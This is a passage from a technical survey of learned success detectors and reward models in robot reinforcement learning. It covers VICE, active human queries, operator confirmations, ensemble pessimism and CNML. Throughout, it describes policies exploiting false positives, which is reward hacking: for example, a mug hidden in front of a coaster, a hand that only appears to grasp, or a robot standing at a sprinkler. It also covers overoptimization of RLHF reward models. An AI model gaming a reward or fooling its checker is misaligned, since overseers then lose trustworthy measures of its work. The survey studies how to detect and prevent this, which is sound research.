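A fixed η may also explain why the non-negative GAIL policies levelled off and eventually declined on both arm tasks late in training. Xu and Denil suggest that this happened because the method's guarantees hold for a fixed dataset, whereas here the data change constantly and several components interact. Under the formula, however, the average ideal score over the policy's states is exactly η as long as η · p_examples(s) never exceeds p_policy(s). In the lifting task, the share of the policy's states that the classifier accepted rose until it was close to η, which Xu and Denil present as a sign that the classifier was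 working correctly. But if a policy succeeds in more than half of the states that the classifier sees, a classifier with η = 0.5 has to undervalue some of the successes.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same loss on a fixed collection of recorded attempts and also sets η to 0.5. A constant is easier to defend there because the mixture doesn't change during training, though 0.5 may still be far from the true share.

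### Which successes the examples show

Positive-unlabeled learning also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the successes in the policy's data. If all the photographs show the mug's handle pointing right, the ideal classifier gives a score of zero to a mug on the coaster with its handle pointing left, whatever the value of η. A real network may generalize across handle directions, but the loss does not require it to.

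Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021), show that this problem goes deeper than any one method. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a state solves the task is

p(success | s) = p_user(s | success) · p_user(success) / p_user(s).

The examples show only the first factor, how often s appears among successes, and not how often the user visited s in total. A state may be common among the examples because it nearly always counts as success, or just because the user visited it often.

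Earlier methods, including VICE, fill the gap by implicitly assuming that the user visits each state as often as it appears in the robot's data. In one example, a person collecting success examples for a cleaning robot tends to put objects away on shelves at eye level, while the robot mostly handles things near the floor. Under the assumption, the robot would conclude that high shelves are a better result than low ones. It would earn less reward for using low shelves, even though they are acceptable and may be much easier for it to reach.

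Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the robot will eventually succeed, without a separate reward model. They compared this with VICE and both positive-unlabeled methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples each. None of those three methods made progress on the harder tasks, such as picking an object from a bin or hammering a nail. The researchers were comparing their own method with its competitors, but they did check that every method could solve a simple reaching task. The results on lifting and stacking may therefore not carry over to harder tasks. The experiments measure task performance, so they don't show whether the older methods failed because of false positives, faded rewards or something else.

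### What new negatives can't fix

Retraining can only separate states that look different to the classifier. If the mug in front of the coaster produces exactly the same image as some success examples, both get the same score, and labelling that image as a failure more often lowers the reward for both. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object, which would be another such case if a real grasp looked the same from that angle.

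Choosing success examples that all show the coaster clearly can help. Images in which the gripper hides the coaster then match none of the examples, and their scores fall towards zero once the policy starts producing them. This creates a false negative whenever the mug really is on the coaster behind the gripper, but that is usually acceptable because the robot can learn to move its arm away.

Near misses are harder to correct because a toy held just above a towel looks almost the same as a toy lying on it, and a network that lowers its score for one will probably lower it for the other. Once the policy learns to hold the toy above the towel, VICE adds many of these near misses to the negatives. They may sharpen the classifier's boundary or lower the reward for real success, depending on how much detail the network can distinguish and how many successes are already among the negatives.

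### Robot systems since 2024

SERL offers a choice of three rewards: a hand-written rule, a fixed binary classifier, or VICE. Luo and colleagues didn't use VICE in their experiments. They used a hand-written rule for inserting a circuit board, and fixed classifiers for routing a cable and for moving an object between bins. Each policy succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials after 20 to 105 minutes of training. These results support fixed classifiers on short tasks with demonstrations. HIL-SERL and *PAKT* also used fixed classifiers.

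The closest recent system to VICE is RLER, from *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). It starts with a policy trained on recorded examples and a reward model that predicts the probability of success. It then alternates between adapting the reward model to the policy's newest attempts and improving the policy with the adapted reward. The paper's reasoning is close to VICE's: a policy meets new kinds of failure as it learns, so the reward model has to keep up.

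On real robot tasks, RLER raised the overall success rate by 20% to 26% over the starting policy and by 8% to 12% over training with a fixed reward model. The versions had the same amount of data and policy training, so the second comparison isolates the effect of adapting the reward. The benefit was clearest in situations unlike those in the training data, where a fixed detector should be least reliable. However, much of the total gain came without adaptation, and a higher success rate doesn't show that false positives became rarer. In the drawer experiments, wrong-object failures rose along with success, so counting each kind of failure before and after adaptation would be a more direct test.

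## Asking a human about the states the classifier rates highest

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a failure, and positive-unlabeled learning requires someone to guess what share of those states are successes. A person can tell whether a state is a success by looking at it, but a run produces far too many states to label them all. In 2019, Singh and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing which states a person should label.

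### The query rule

Their algorithm is called reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). An active query is a request to a human to label one state that the algorithm has selected. RAQ starts with a classifier trained on a small set of labelled images and then repeats four steps:

1. The policy trains for a fixed number of steps with log p as its reward, where p is the classifier's success probability.
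2. The software goes through all the states the robot has reached since the last query and selects the one with the highest p.
3. A person looks at the image of that state and answers whether it shows a success.
4. The software adds the image to the training set with the person's answer as its label, and trains the classifier a little further.

Singh and colleagues set the interval between queries based on the expected length of the run and the number of labels they were willing to give.

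Suppose the robot has started leaving the mug in front of the coaster, where the classifier outputs 0.95. If no other image in the interval scores higher, the person sees that one and answers "no". The classifier then trains on the image as a failure, and the image's score should fall. Because the software recomputes old rewards, one answer can also reduce the reward for earlier visits to that state.

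### Highest score or greatest uncertainty

Active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples to label, usually selects the examples a model is least sure about. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's output, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of success. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5. Selecting the most uncertain state and selecting the highest-rated state lead to different choices among three invented states of the mug.

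| State | Score p | Entropy (bits) | Reward log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug far from the coaster | 0.01 | 0.08 | −4.61 |
| Mug touching the coaster's edge | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Mug in front of the coaster, hiding it | 0.95 | 0.29 | −0.05 |

The entropy rule selects the state with the mug at the coaster's edge for a human to label. That label would sharpen the classifier's boundary, but the policy gets more reward for placing the mug in front of the coaster and would keep placing it there. The highest-score rule selects that state for labeling.

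Singh and colleagues argue that queries are meant to remove false positives, which doesn't require a classifier that is accurate everywhere. False positives occur only among states with high scores, so those are the ones to check. Failures are also easy to find in most tasks, so labels for the uncertain states that an entropy rule would select seldom add anything useful. Singh and colleagues report that this rule did not work well in practice but publish no figures for the comparison.

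Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, compared similar rules and reached a different result. Their method, ReQueST, learns a model of how the environment behaves, generates imagined behaviour with it, and asks a user to label that behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral. Each round produces four kinds of query:

- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to find false positives
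- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward
- behaviour on which several reward models disagree most
- behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled

In a simple navigation task, asking the user about the states with the highest predicted reward revealed a false positive. The demonstrations led up and to the right towards a goal region, and the reward model extrapolated that going past the goal in the same direction was also good. A success detector that accepts a mug pushed past the coaster makes the same kind of error. The first queries were about states in the far corner, and the user's labels corrected the model.

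But when Reddy and colleagues left out one kind of query at a time, the navigation results got worse only without the uncertainty queries, and leaving out the highest-reward queries did no harm. The two papers may not conflict, because this test measured the reward model's accuracy on points spread evenly over the map, not on the places a policy would go. The novelty queries also tended to land in the corners, so they may have caught the same error. The states were only two coordinates, which makes uncertainty much easier to estimate than it is for camera images, and the users were simulated.

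The drawer experiments give some indirect support to the highest-score rule. In the warm-start runs, most of the attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures, so a person who labelled only those attempts would have found the problem.

### Combining queries with policy-visited negatives

RAQ learns only from the few states that a person labels, whereas VICE learns from all of the states but never receives a new example of success. Singh and colleagues combined the two as VICE-RAQ. It runs their off-policy version of VICE, and at fixed intervals a person labels the state with the highest f(s), VICE's learned estimate of the log-probability of success. If the person labels the state a success, the software adds its image to the success examples. Otherwise it stores nothing, because VICE already treats every state in the replay buffer as a failure.

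So a "no" from the human has no effect on the classifier in VICE-RAQ. Singh and colleagues justify the query rule by its ability to expose false positives. In the combined method, however, the negatives collected from states the policy visits do this, and queries help only by adding successes. Querying the highest-scoring state still makes sense for finding successes, since the human is most likely to answer "yes" to it.

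New successes make a small set of examples harder to memorize. Because they come from the robot's own run, details such as the lighting no longer set all the examples apart from the policy's successes. They also partly offset the mislabelling of real successes as failures. A confirmed image stays in the replay buffer, where it still counts as a failure, but it carries far more weight as an example. If it is one of 81 examples and one of 6,200 states in the buffer, its ideal score in balanced batches is (1/81) / (1/81 + 1/6,200), or about 0.99. The score falls if the policy reaches the same state repeatedly without further confirmations.

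### The 2019 experiments

In simulation, Singh and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks with a seven-joint arm: pushing a mug onto a coaster, opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees, and lifting a tennis ball to 20 cm above the table. They provided 10 goal images per task and ran each method with five random seeds. A simulated user received a query every 25,000 steps for the mug, every 10,000 for the door and every 1,000 for the ball.

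VICE-RAQ solved the mug task in all five runs, succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the door, and did much better than every other method on the ball. RAQ alone solved the mug and door tasks in some runs and failed in others. On the door, training on the correct 0/1 reward failed in all but one run, just as the fixed classifier did, so some of VICE-RAQ's advantage, like VICE's, must come from smoother guidance.

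The real-robot experiments used a Sawyer arm and 80 goal images per task.

| Task | Steps | Duration | Queries | Time between queries | Share of states labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 | 90 minutes | 25 | 3.6 minutes | 0.40% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 25,000 | 4 hours | 50 | 4.8 minutes | 0.20% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 19,000 | 3 hours | 75 | 2.4 minutes | 0.39% |

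Over the three tasks, the person labelled 150 of about 50,000 states, or 0.3%. For comparison, Singh and colleagues note that Christiano's team needed about a thousand human comparisons and tens of millions of steps even in simulation. The next table gives each final policy's success rate over 10 trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | RAQ | Off-policy VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
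| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The gaps between 0% and 100% are too large to be chance, but the smaller ones are less certain. If two policies were equally good, a split as uneven as ten successes against six would occur about 9% of the time. The results show that queries helped VICE on the mug and that policy-visited negatives helped RAQ on the books, but the cloth task doesn't distinguish the three better methods. Ten trials of a final policy also don't show how much the result would vary between training runs, and in simulation it varied a lot for both RAQ and VICE.

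Singh and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 answers were "no", so it's unclear how often the rule caught a false positive. The 0% results also reflect the methods of the time. Their classifier had only two convolutional layers and 80 success images to train on, while HIL-SERL did well with fixed classifiers, using a pre-trained network, many more images and an operator's help.

### Learning from an operator's confirmations

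In many recent systems, an operator watches the whole run and can give verdicts without waiting to be asked. In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues clicked a button to mark successes, but only while collecting images for their fixed classifier. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead keep updating the classifier with the operator's confirmations during training. They were mainly concerned with changes in lighting, which can make a fixed classifier misjudge states it used to judge correctly.

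EvoHIL gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode when the operator confirms success, or when the classifier's output exceeds 0.95 for two consecutive frames. Requiring two frames prevents a single misclassified frame from producing a reward.

For training the classifier, only the operator's confirmations count as successes. Every other frame becomes a provisional failure, even if the classifier has just rewarded it. Zhang and colleagues designed this rule to prevent a feedback loop in which the classifier accepts a false positive, trains on it as a success, and becomes still more confident about it. Each update then works as follows:

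- The software draws five provisional failures for every confirmed success and varies the cropping and colours of the successes.
- A penalty with weight 0.1 discourages the outputs from drifting away from those of the original classifier.
- The software sets aside a quarter of the data for testing and accepts the new classifier only if its balanced accuracy there exceeds 0.92. It rejects the update if either the training or the test data lack one of the two classes.
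- After an accepted update, the weights of the classifier in use move a tenth of the way towards the new ones. If the new weights stayed the same, it would take seven updates to cover half the distance.

Zhang and colleagues don't recompute old rewards in EvoHIL, to give the critic a stable history, so a correction affects only future visits. The replay buffer holds 200,000 steps, and the runs in which they tracked the classifier lasted 40,000 and 100,000 steps, so a false reward from the first minutes stays in the buffer until the run ends. In Singh's algorithm, the same reward would fall as soon as the classifier improved.

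The provisional failures include some real successes. If the operator confirms a success in a given state with probability q, the chance of a confirmation is q times the chance of success. Zhang and colleagues point out that a constant q preserves the ranking of states, but a varying q may not. For example, a state that is a success 80% of the time has a confirmation rate of 40% if the operator confirms half of its successes. A state that is a success only 50% of the time ranks higher, at 45%, if the operator confirms 90% of its successes. A good classifier may also reward a success and end the episode before the operator has reacted. Unless the operator confirms it afterward, that success becomes a training example of failure, so better classifiers may produce more of these errors.

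Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the updates by training a low-cost SO-101 arm on two tasks and changing the scene twice during each run. They measured the balanced accuracy of the classifiers' predictions against the operator's confirmations.

| Task | Steps | Updated classifier at the end | Original classifier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push candy | 40,000 | 96% | 46% |
| Stow a medicine box | 100,000 | 91% | 40% |

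The original classifiers ended up no better than a classifier that rejected everything, which would score 50%. The updated classifier's agreement dropped after each scene change and then recovered. In the stowing task, it fell to about 65% after one change.

Zhang and colleagues stress that these percentages measure agreement with the operator's confirmations, not accuracy in recognizing success. If the classifier accepts a real success that the operator did not confirm, that counts as an error. Each curve comes from a single run. Each point uses a sample of up to 256 frames from the same accumulated data on which the classifier trains, so a classifier could reach a high figure partly by memorizing those frames.

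The success rates are more informative. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the system under a strong change of lighting.

| Version | Push candy | Stow a medicine box | Trials per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 20% | 15% | 60 |
| EvoHIL without the updated classifier | 70% | 47% | 30 |
| EvoHIL without its new way of generating movements | 88% | 69% | 30 |
| Complete EvoHIL | 93% | 73% | 60 |

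Updating the classifier added 23 points on one task and 26 on the other, each more than twice its standard error. But each figure comes from one selected policy, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have selected policies partly on the same evaluations. EvoHIL, unlike HIL-SERL, also trained on recordings that software had altered to imitate other lighting. The paper doesn't count false positives either, so the gain may come from recognizing successes that the original classifier missed under the new lighting.

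### What the person can see

A misleading camera image can fool the person labeling it as well as the classifier, as happened with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The highest-score rule makes such mistakes more likely because it selects the images that look most like success. Because queries are several minutes apart, the scene may also have changed by the time the person is asked, in which case they can't check the label by looking at the table.

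In VICE-RAQ, a wrong "yes" is more harmful than a wrong "no" because it puts a false positive among the success examples for the rest of the run. With 80 correct examples, one such mistake makes up just over 1% of the set. In the previous section's example, which had the same proportion, the false positive kept a high score until the policy began to visit it often.

An operator who watches the robot directly, as in EvoHIL, may notice that the mug isn't on the coaster even if the camera can't show it. This can make the labels correct, but a classifier trained on them may still not be useful. If 30 of 100 identical-looking images are real successes and all the images have equal weight, the ideal classifier scores every image 0.3. At a threshold of 0.95, none of the 100 would earn a reward. The policy could then learn only from the operator's confirmations or from successes that look different.

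Sometimes the image does show the problem, but the person overlooks it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) identify which features of the task a person's earlier teaching covered poorly, then ask about those features and explain what to look for. In simulation, the targeted questions did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when there were few queries. In a study with real users, the questions and the explanations each helped, and they helped more together. Users choose the better of two behaviours, so the results may not carry over to yes-or-no labels. The idea would still suit near misses, such as a toy held just above a towel, where the person could be told to check for a gap.

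### Repeated questions and missed errors

The highest-scoring state may look almost the same from one query to the next, especially once the policy keeps repeating the same behaviour. Reddy and colleagues saw a related problem in a car-racing game. When they asked only about the behaviour of a policy that maximized the learned reward, the queries lacked variety and rarely showed the car leaving the road, so the reward model had trouble distinguishing good driving from bad. They suggest selecting queries by both predicted reward and novelty, but didn't test this.

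Repetition can also make the success examples less varied. If the classifier rejects a mug on the coaster whenever its handle points left, that state never gets the highest score. VICE-RAQ would then never ask the person about it, and would collect more and more examples with the handle pointing right.

A real success can also hide a false positive. Suppose the classifier gives 0.97 to the mug on the coaster and 0.95 to the mug in front of it. As soon as the robot succeeds at least once in every interval, each query shows a real success, so the person sees nothing wrong and RAQ would never correct the false positive. VICE-RAQ would be less affected because it treats the false positive as a failure without asking.

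Errors can also go unnoticed between queries. Singh and colleagues asked about the mug every 250 steps. If an episode lasted 20 steps, about 12 episodes would pass between queries, and each could end in the same false positive. Asking about the top few states at a time would help when those states differ, but it would use up the labels sooner.

### How much attention it takes

Singh and colleagues consider the roughly 50 queries per run a limitation, particularly because each new task has to be learned from scratch. Other methods need more queries. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that learns a correction to a hand-written reward. Five volunteers answered 400 comparison questions for a single window-opening task.

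In systems with a full-time operator, that person does far more than provide labels. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across five real tasks, operators training a robot with HIL-SERL had to steer it for an average of 47.1% of all steps. The paper's own method reduced this to 32.3%. Confirming a success adds little work for an operator who is already that involved, but it would be a poor reason to hire one.

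A robot can save human attention by asking only when it seems to need help. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) have the robot request help when progress stalls or reverses, with a waiting period after each request and a fixed limit on the number of requests. The human supplies an action instead of a success label. In a simulated cube-picking task, this method reached 100% success with about half as many requests as asking at every opportunity. Asking at random moments did equally well with slightly fewer requests, which Muraleedharan and J H attribute to the simplicity of the task.

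Asking a human only when progress stalls works poorly for catching exploitation if the success detector measures progress. A policy that has found a false positive earns steadily more reward, so the software registers progress and doesn't trigger a request for help. Asking at fixed intervals at least guarantees that a human checks.

Other researchers try to remove the operator's verdict. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) replaced the operator's keyboard signal for success with a learned reward on three real-robot tasks, using three demonstration videos per task. The success rate rose steadily, and the operator had to intervene less and less. When RoboReward supplied the reward instead, it struggled to tell near misses from successes, interventions remained frequent, and the success rate didn't improve reliably. Without a verdict to give, the operator can influence training only by correcting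 the robot's movements.

### Questions about what optimization has produced

Uncertainty remains a common basis for choosing questions. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes software that queries people after each episode about the states and actions on which it is least certain.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, follow a principle closer to Singh's. They train a policy on a flawed hand-written reward, then ask a person to compare its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human examples. If the first policy exploits the reward, its attempts score high on that reward but lose the comparison.

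The answers train a correction that the software adds to the original reward. When the person prefers the attempt with the lower score, the correction could either raise that attempt's score or lower the other's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add penalties that favour lowering the other's score, which targets false positives, and that leave the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the person. The penalties fade during training in case the original reward is also too low in places.

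They tested the method on four simulated problems: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, all the tomatoes look watered when the robot stands at a sprinkler, so it can earn reward there without watering them, much as a robot can fool a success detector. Two of the baselines, including the method from *Residual Reward Models*, ask a human about the pairs of attempts on which their reward models are most uncertain. After two rounds of corrections, the new method beat every baseline on three of the problems and matched the best one on traffic, and at the end it still matched or beat all of them on every problem.

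To test whether the questions or the penalties were responsible for the full method's results, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added the penalties to the baselines that repair the reward. These baselines still needed more answers than the full method on every problem except traffic. Without the penalties, the full method was less stable and did worse on all four problems, so both parts contributed.

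The labels came from a simulated person who judged by the true reward, with some randomness, and so could never be fooled by a camera angle. The rewards were hand-written formulas instead of image classifiers. A robot engineer could make the same comparison by showing someone the robot's attempts from before and after training, which might reveal a new habit that single images don't. But the repair doesn't always last. In the insulin problem, the policy eventually got worse again when training continued for longer than it had during the repair.

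## Uncertainty estimates, from ensembles to normalized maximum likelihood

A person can check only a small share of the states a robot reaches. For the others, software could estimate how far to trust the detector's score and set the reward accordingly. The success probability p doesn't provide that estimate. An output of 0.5 may mean that half of all similar images show successes, or that the classifier was trained on no similar images. An output near 1 can be unreliable too. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the classifier gave a probability of almost 1 to a mug 60 cm along the table, although none of its training examples lay beyond 30 cm.

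Calibration adjusts a detector's probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the states with a score of 0.8 are successes, but this doesn't solve the problem. *RoboJev* (2026), an open success detector built on a pretrained vision-language model, uses temperature scaling, a common method that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant. This moves all the probabilities towards 0.5 or all of them away from it, but keeps their order, so a false positive that outscored a real success still outscores it.

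An uncertainty estimate adds a second number to the detector's output, which should be large wherever the training data don't determine the answer. Xu and Denil's gate, which withheld the reward in states unlike the reward model's training data, was an early example.

### Paying less when detectors disagree

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, meaning several detectors for the same task that differ in their random starting weights or their data. The detectors should agree where the training data determine the answer, and their scores should spread out elsewhere because each detector generalizes differently. A pessimistic reward is lower when the scores spread out. It may be the minimum of the scores, or their mean minus k standard deviations.

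Suppose the robot leaves the mug in front of the coaster, and five detectors score the image 0.95, 0.20, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.85. The mean is 0.64. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.103, so the standard deviation is 0.32. With k = 1, the reward is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. Using the minimum score instead gives a reward of 0.20. A single detector chosen at random from the five would have a three-in-five chance of giving a reward of 0.85 or more.

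The table compares this state with two others. In the second column, the mug is on the coaster and the detectors output 0.97, 0.92, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.93. In the third, the mug is in front of the coaster again, but all five detectors output 0.90.

| Rule | False positive, detectors disagree | Real success | False positive, detectors agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
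| Mean minus half the variance | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The median gives little protection in the first column because three of the five detectors made the mistake. The variance penalty is also weak because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. A penalty designed for rewards on a wider scale therefore needs a much larger weight here.

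How pessimistic to be depends on how hard the policy optimizes. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers the usual rules. For k detectors with scores r₁ to r_k, the reward is

−β · log[(exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−r_k/β)) / k],

where β is the same penalty for leaving the starting policy as before. When β is large, the formula gives the mean. The next term in its expansion subtracts the variance divided by 2β, and as β approaches zero the result approaches the minimum. For the five disagreeing scores, it gives 0.59 at an optimization strength 1/β of 1, 0.42 at 5 and 0.27 at 20. A policy under weak optimization can tolerate the mean, but one under strong optimization needs something close to the minimum.

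Pessimism also means rejecting some real successes. The detector in the first section accepted 95% of successes and 4% of failures. If five such detectors erred independently and a reward required all five to accept, about one failure in ten million would be rewarded, but only 77% of successes would be. Rejecting a success mostly slows learning, so this would be a good trade.

### Errors that every detector shares

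Detectors trained for the same task rarely make independent errors. If every detector mistakes the same 1% of failures for successes, the ensemble accepts at least that 1%, no matter how many detectors it contains.

Worse, the third column of the table shows that a pessimistic rule can make a shared error more attractive. Detectors that agree on a mistake incur no penalty for disagreement, whereas a real success usually incurs a small one. Under the mean, the false positive scores slightly less than the real success, 0.90 against 0.91. Under the minimum, it scores 0.90 against 0.80. With the minimum and an optimization strength of 20, training would multiply the false positive's probability by a factor about seven times as large as the factor for the real success.

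Detectors can share errors because they were trained on the same wrong labels, as when people judged the simulated hand's grasp from a misleading camera angle. Their training data may also lack the same kinds of negative examples, or they may use the same pretrained backbone, the large network that turns an image into features before a small final part scores it.

Ensemble members may also extrapolate in the same direction. In the one-dimensional example, five classifiers with the same slope could put the boundary between failure and success at 10, 13, 15, 18 and 22 cm. All of them classify every training example correctly, since the negatives lie below 5 cm and the coaster is at 30 cm. At 17 cm their scores range from 0.12 to 0.94, so the minimum is suitably low. At 60 cm all five give practically 1. Disagreement between the classifiers therefore reveals uncertainty near the boundary but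 not far from the data, where a policy may well end up.

### What language-model experiments found

Researchers first tested pessimistic ensembles against this kind of exploitation on language models, with reward models that were small by today's standards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judges to choose between pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those choices. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data and differing only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples.

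They then optimized a language model in two ways. The simpler way, best-of-n, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n as large as 12,500, the judge's score did not drop with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did drop with the mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

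With reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced the drop but didn't prevent it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting policy prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance a good deal. Ensembles of four or five members were enough. The noisy version used randomly flipped labels, which have no pattern for all five models to learn, so it probably tested ensembles on a kind of error they handle well.

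Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much ensemble members need to differ. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy for each task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overestimate the same responses.

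An ensemble with varied pretraining therefore worked better. In a summarization task with the largest models, best-of-n selection with such an ensemble beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts, as scored by a still larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. How the scores were combined mattered less. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, which doesn't fit Coste's results with noisy labels. The smallest reward models were an exception on one task, where pessimistic rules did slightly better.

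Even the more varied ensembles failed in the same way as their members. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for summary quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving far from the training data, where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still treats failures shared by every member as a limit of the method.

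An ensemble needs less compute when its members share a backbone. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three small output layers to one network and found that they performed about as well as three separate reward models. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't show that shared-backbone ensembles can match ensembles whose members were pretrained differently.

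### Little evidence from robots

Robotics researchers have rarely, if ever, published a policy trained on the minimum of several success detectors, or on their mean minus a deviation. They usually use a single detector. *PAKT*, for example, uses one classifier per task, with a small trained part on top of a frozen pretrained ResNet-10, and gives a reward when the output exceeds 0.85. Training five such classifiers per task would take little extra work. But if the frozen network produces nearly the same features for a mug on the coaster and a mug in front of it, all five will score the two images alike.

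*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares several uncertainty scores, some of which measure how far two separately trained robot policies differ. This difference can show, before the robot acts, that it is in an unfamiliar situation, but it doesn't show whether a detector will misjudge the result.

Luo and colleagues used Robometer and RoboReward-8B only separately in the drawer experiments. If they had rewarded the policy with the minimum of the two scores, it would probably have learned roughly what it learned from Robometer alone. For attempts that opened a drawer, RoboReward-8B's average ratings were close to 5 out of 5, or about 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Robometer's averages were between 0.6 and 0.76, so the minimum would usually equal Robometer's score. Putting both models on a common scale would make them contribute equally, but neither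 reliably tells one drawer from another.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, provide broader evidence that robot detectors share errors. They tested how well 27 models judged whether each step in 1,117 videos of real robots brought the task closer to completion or set it back. On attempts with a wrong object, a wrong destination or a skipped step, most models that saw a single camera view scored worse than a rule that always answers "closer", on a measure that weights both answers equally. The models differ widely in size, maker and training, so varied pretraining alone probably wouldn't remove this error.

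None of the 27 models could indicate when the evidence was insufficient to judge. When the camera didn't show the task at all, most models that compared two frames at a time still reported progress. According to the survey, two newer designs include a measure of confidence. WARP-RM predicts a distribution over progress values instead of a single value, and RARM gives less weight to uncertain matches with a reference demonstration. Nobody has tested whether their confidence falls when the camera doesn't capture the detail that determines success.

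Asking one model the same question in different ways can also reveal disagreement, with less compute than an ensemble. In the survey, the decision model Jev 1.14 received either two frames or the whole sequence, and its two sets of answers matched on about two-thirds of the steps. Such disagreement may come from the format of the question rather than real uncertainty about the task, and both versions miss anything the model can't see in the images.

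### Refitting the classifier with both labels

Conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML) estimates uncertainty with a single kind of classifier. To score a state s, it asks how easily the classifier could have learned either answer:

1. Add s to the training data with the label "success", train the classifier to convergence, and write down the probability a that it now gives to success in s.
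2. Add s with the label "failure" instead, train again from the original data, and write down the probability b that it now gives to failure in s.
3. Normalize the two, so that the score is a/(a + b).

If s looks like hundreds of known failures, the first classifier can hardly fit a success label for s, so a might be 0.05, while b is about 0.99. The score is 0.05/1.04, or about 0.05. If s resembles nothing in the data, a flexible network can learn either label for s while still fitting the other examples. Both a and b are then close to 1, and the score is about 0.5.

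An exact formula follows if the classifier keeps a separate probability for each state and can't generalize. Let G be the number of times s appears among the success examples and N the number of times it appears among the policy-visited negatives. The best-fitting probability of success is the share of successes. Adding a success gives a = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding a failure gives b = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The sum a + b is (N + G + 2)/(N + G + 1), so the score is

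(G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

CNML amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count for every state. A state that is missing from the success examples has G = 0, so it scores 1/(N + 2). This is 0.5 for a new state, 0.33 after one visit, 0.1 after eight and 0.01 after 98. An ordinary classifier that also fits a separate probability for each state would give G/(N + G), which is undefined for a new state and 0 after one visit.

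The CNML estimate depends on which functions the classifier can represent. If the classifier's score can only rise or only fall along the table, it can't learn "failure" at 60 cm without misclassifying the successes at 30 cm. Refitting with that label barely changes the classifier, so b stays near 0 and CNML gives the mug past the coaster a success probability of almost 1, as the ensemble did.

Near misses are a problem even for a flexible network. If the mug in front of the coaster looks much like the success examples, the "success" refit might give a = 0.98 and the "failure" refit only b = 0.30, for a score of 0.77. CNML reduces confidence in strange states but protects much less against false positives that resemble success.

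### MURAL's shortcut

Training two classifiers to convergence for every state is too slow for computing a reward. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) replaces the repeated training with meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new training problems. It builds 2n problems from n stored states, each consisting of the full dataset plus one of the states labeled "success" or "failure". It then looks for starting weights from which one training step solves any of these problems well. To score a new state, it takes one step from these weights for each label and normalizes the two resulting probabilities.

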